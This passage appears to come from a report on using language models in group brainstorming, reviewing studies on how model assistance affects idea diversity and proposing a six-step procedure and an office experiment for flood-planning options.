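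The way a model helps people revise their ideas can also affect how varied those ideas are. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people wrote an idea and then refined it with a model. Diversity fell when the model led the rewriting and when it offered suggestions, but not when it only asked questions. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. Planners can easily guard against a loss of variety by keeping every original idea next to the model-edited version.

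The most relevant evidence on groups comes from *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026). In ten workshops, 54 people listed the benefits and risks of an AI system and ways to reduce the risks. Some teams considered a companion chatbot and others a system for allocating donated kidneys. Half the teams had an AI tool that offered hints on request, refined ideas and sorted notes into groups.

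Teams with the tool produced 242 items about the chatbot, compared with 163 from teams without it. Raters also found the items from teams with the tool more plausible and easier to apply, but not clearly more novel. For the kidney system, teams with the tool produced 138 items and teams without it produced 98, with little difference in quality. The chatbot totals come from only three teams with the tool and three without, and the kidney totals from two and two, so one unusually productive team could account for much of either gap.

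The teams mostly turned to the tool when they were stuck or short of time, and one participant said that nobody in the group wanted to use it until they had their own ideas. Another noticed that people became "less critical of what the tool said" under pressure. In earlier workshops, participants had disliked a version that added ideas every few minutes without being asked. The risks people identified themselves tended to concern whole systems and long-term effects, while those the tool suggested mostly concerned what the AI could or couldn't do. This difference is a good reason to record whether a person or the tool first suggested each item, since a merged list could hide a gap in what the tool contributes.

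### A procedure for a group

De Freitas and colleagues propose that people generate ideas privately, pool them anonymously and then review them in a structured meeting. Anonymity may help because junior staff often hold back unusual ideas when senior colleagues are present. Asking a model privately also helps, but only until the group starts judging the ideas. The procedure below adds the model's list and the morphological grid to their proposal.

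| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Each person lists options alone, for at least 20 minutes | Qin and colleagues found less overlap with the model's ideas | Tested on individuals, with arguments about health |
| 2. Someone pools the lists without names | De Freitas and colleagues propose it to reduce self-censorship | Reasoned |
| 3. The group sees which options the model usually suggests | Anderson and colleagues think this could help people resist them | Reasoned |
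| 4. One person checks the grid for empty regions, and the group tries to fill them | Gettys's students benefited from general strategies as cues | Cues tested without a model, grid check reasoned |
| 5. The group asks the model for questions or hints about regions that are still empty | *Partnering with Generative AI* found no narrowing when the model asked questions | Partly tested, on individuals |
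| 6. People judge the options without knowing who or what suggested them | De Freitas and colleagues recommend it | Reasoned |

Twenty minutes is a guess, since Qin's participants needed only about 12 minutes for the whole task.

Showing people the model's usual suggestions could lead them to repeat those suggestions, even if they are told to avoid them. Designers in Jansson and Smith's study copied flawed features despite such a warning, so people should write their own lists before they see the model's. It may also help to show broad categories with their frequencies, such as "flood walls appeared in 19 of 20 sessions", instead of finished proposals. A high frequency means the group doesn't need to search for more flood walls, but it isn't a reason to reject them.

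A group can't discuss every unused configuration, because the flood grid has 127 workable ones. It is quicker for the person checking the grid to look first for values that no option uses, then for allowed pairs of values that no option combines. The flood grid has 85 such pairs. If nobody has combined moving homes with waiting for a trigger, the checker can ask what a plan with both would look like. That question might lead someone to the conditional contracts without the model suggesting them.

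None of the experiments described here took place in a planning or policy office. The participants were mostly students, online workers and people recruited individually. The teams that assessed AI systems had not worked together before. Colleagues who know the river and each other might think of more options on their own, or they might all leave out the same ones.

An office with 24 planners could test whether it matters if people list their own options before or after seeing the model's list. It would randomly assign 12 planners to each order and give both groups the same total time. Someone who doesn't know which group wrote which options would then place them on the grid. The office should count the workable configurations on each person's list and in each group's pooled list, because Anderson and colleagues' results suggest that the pooled count can fall while the individual counts hold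 steady. Each group gives only one pooled total, so the office would need to repeat the test on several problems, swapping the groups each time, before changing how it works.
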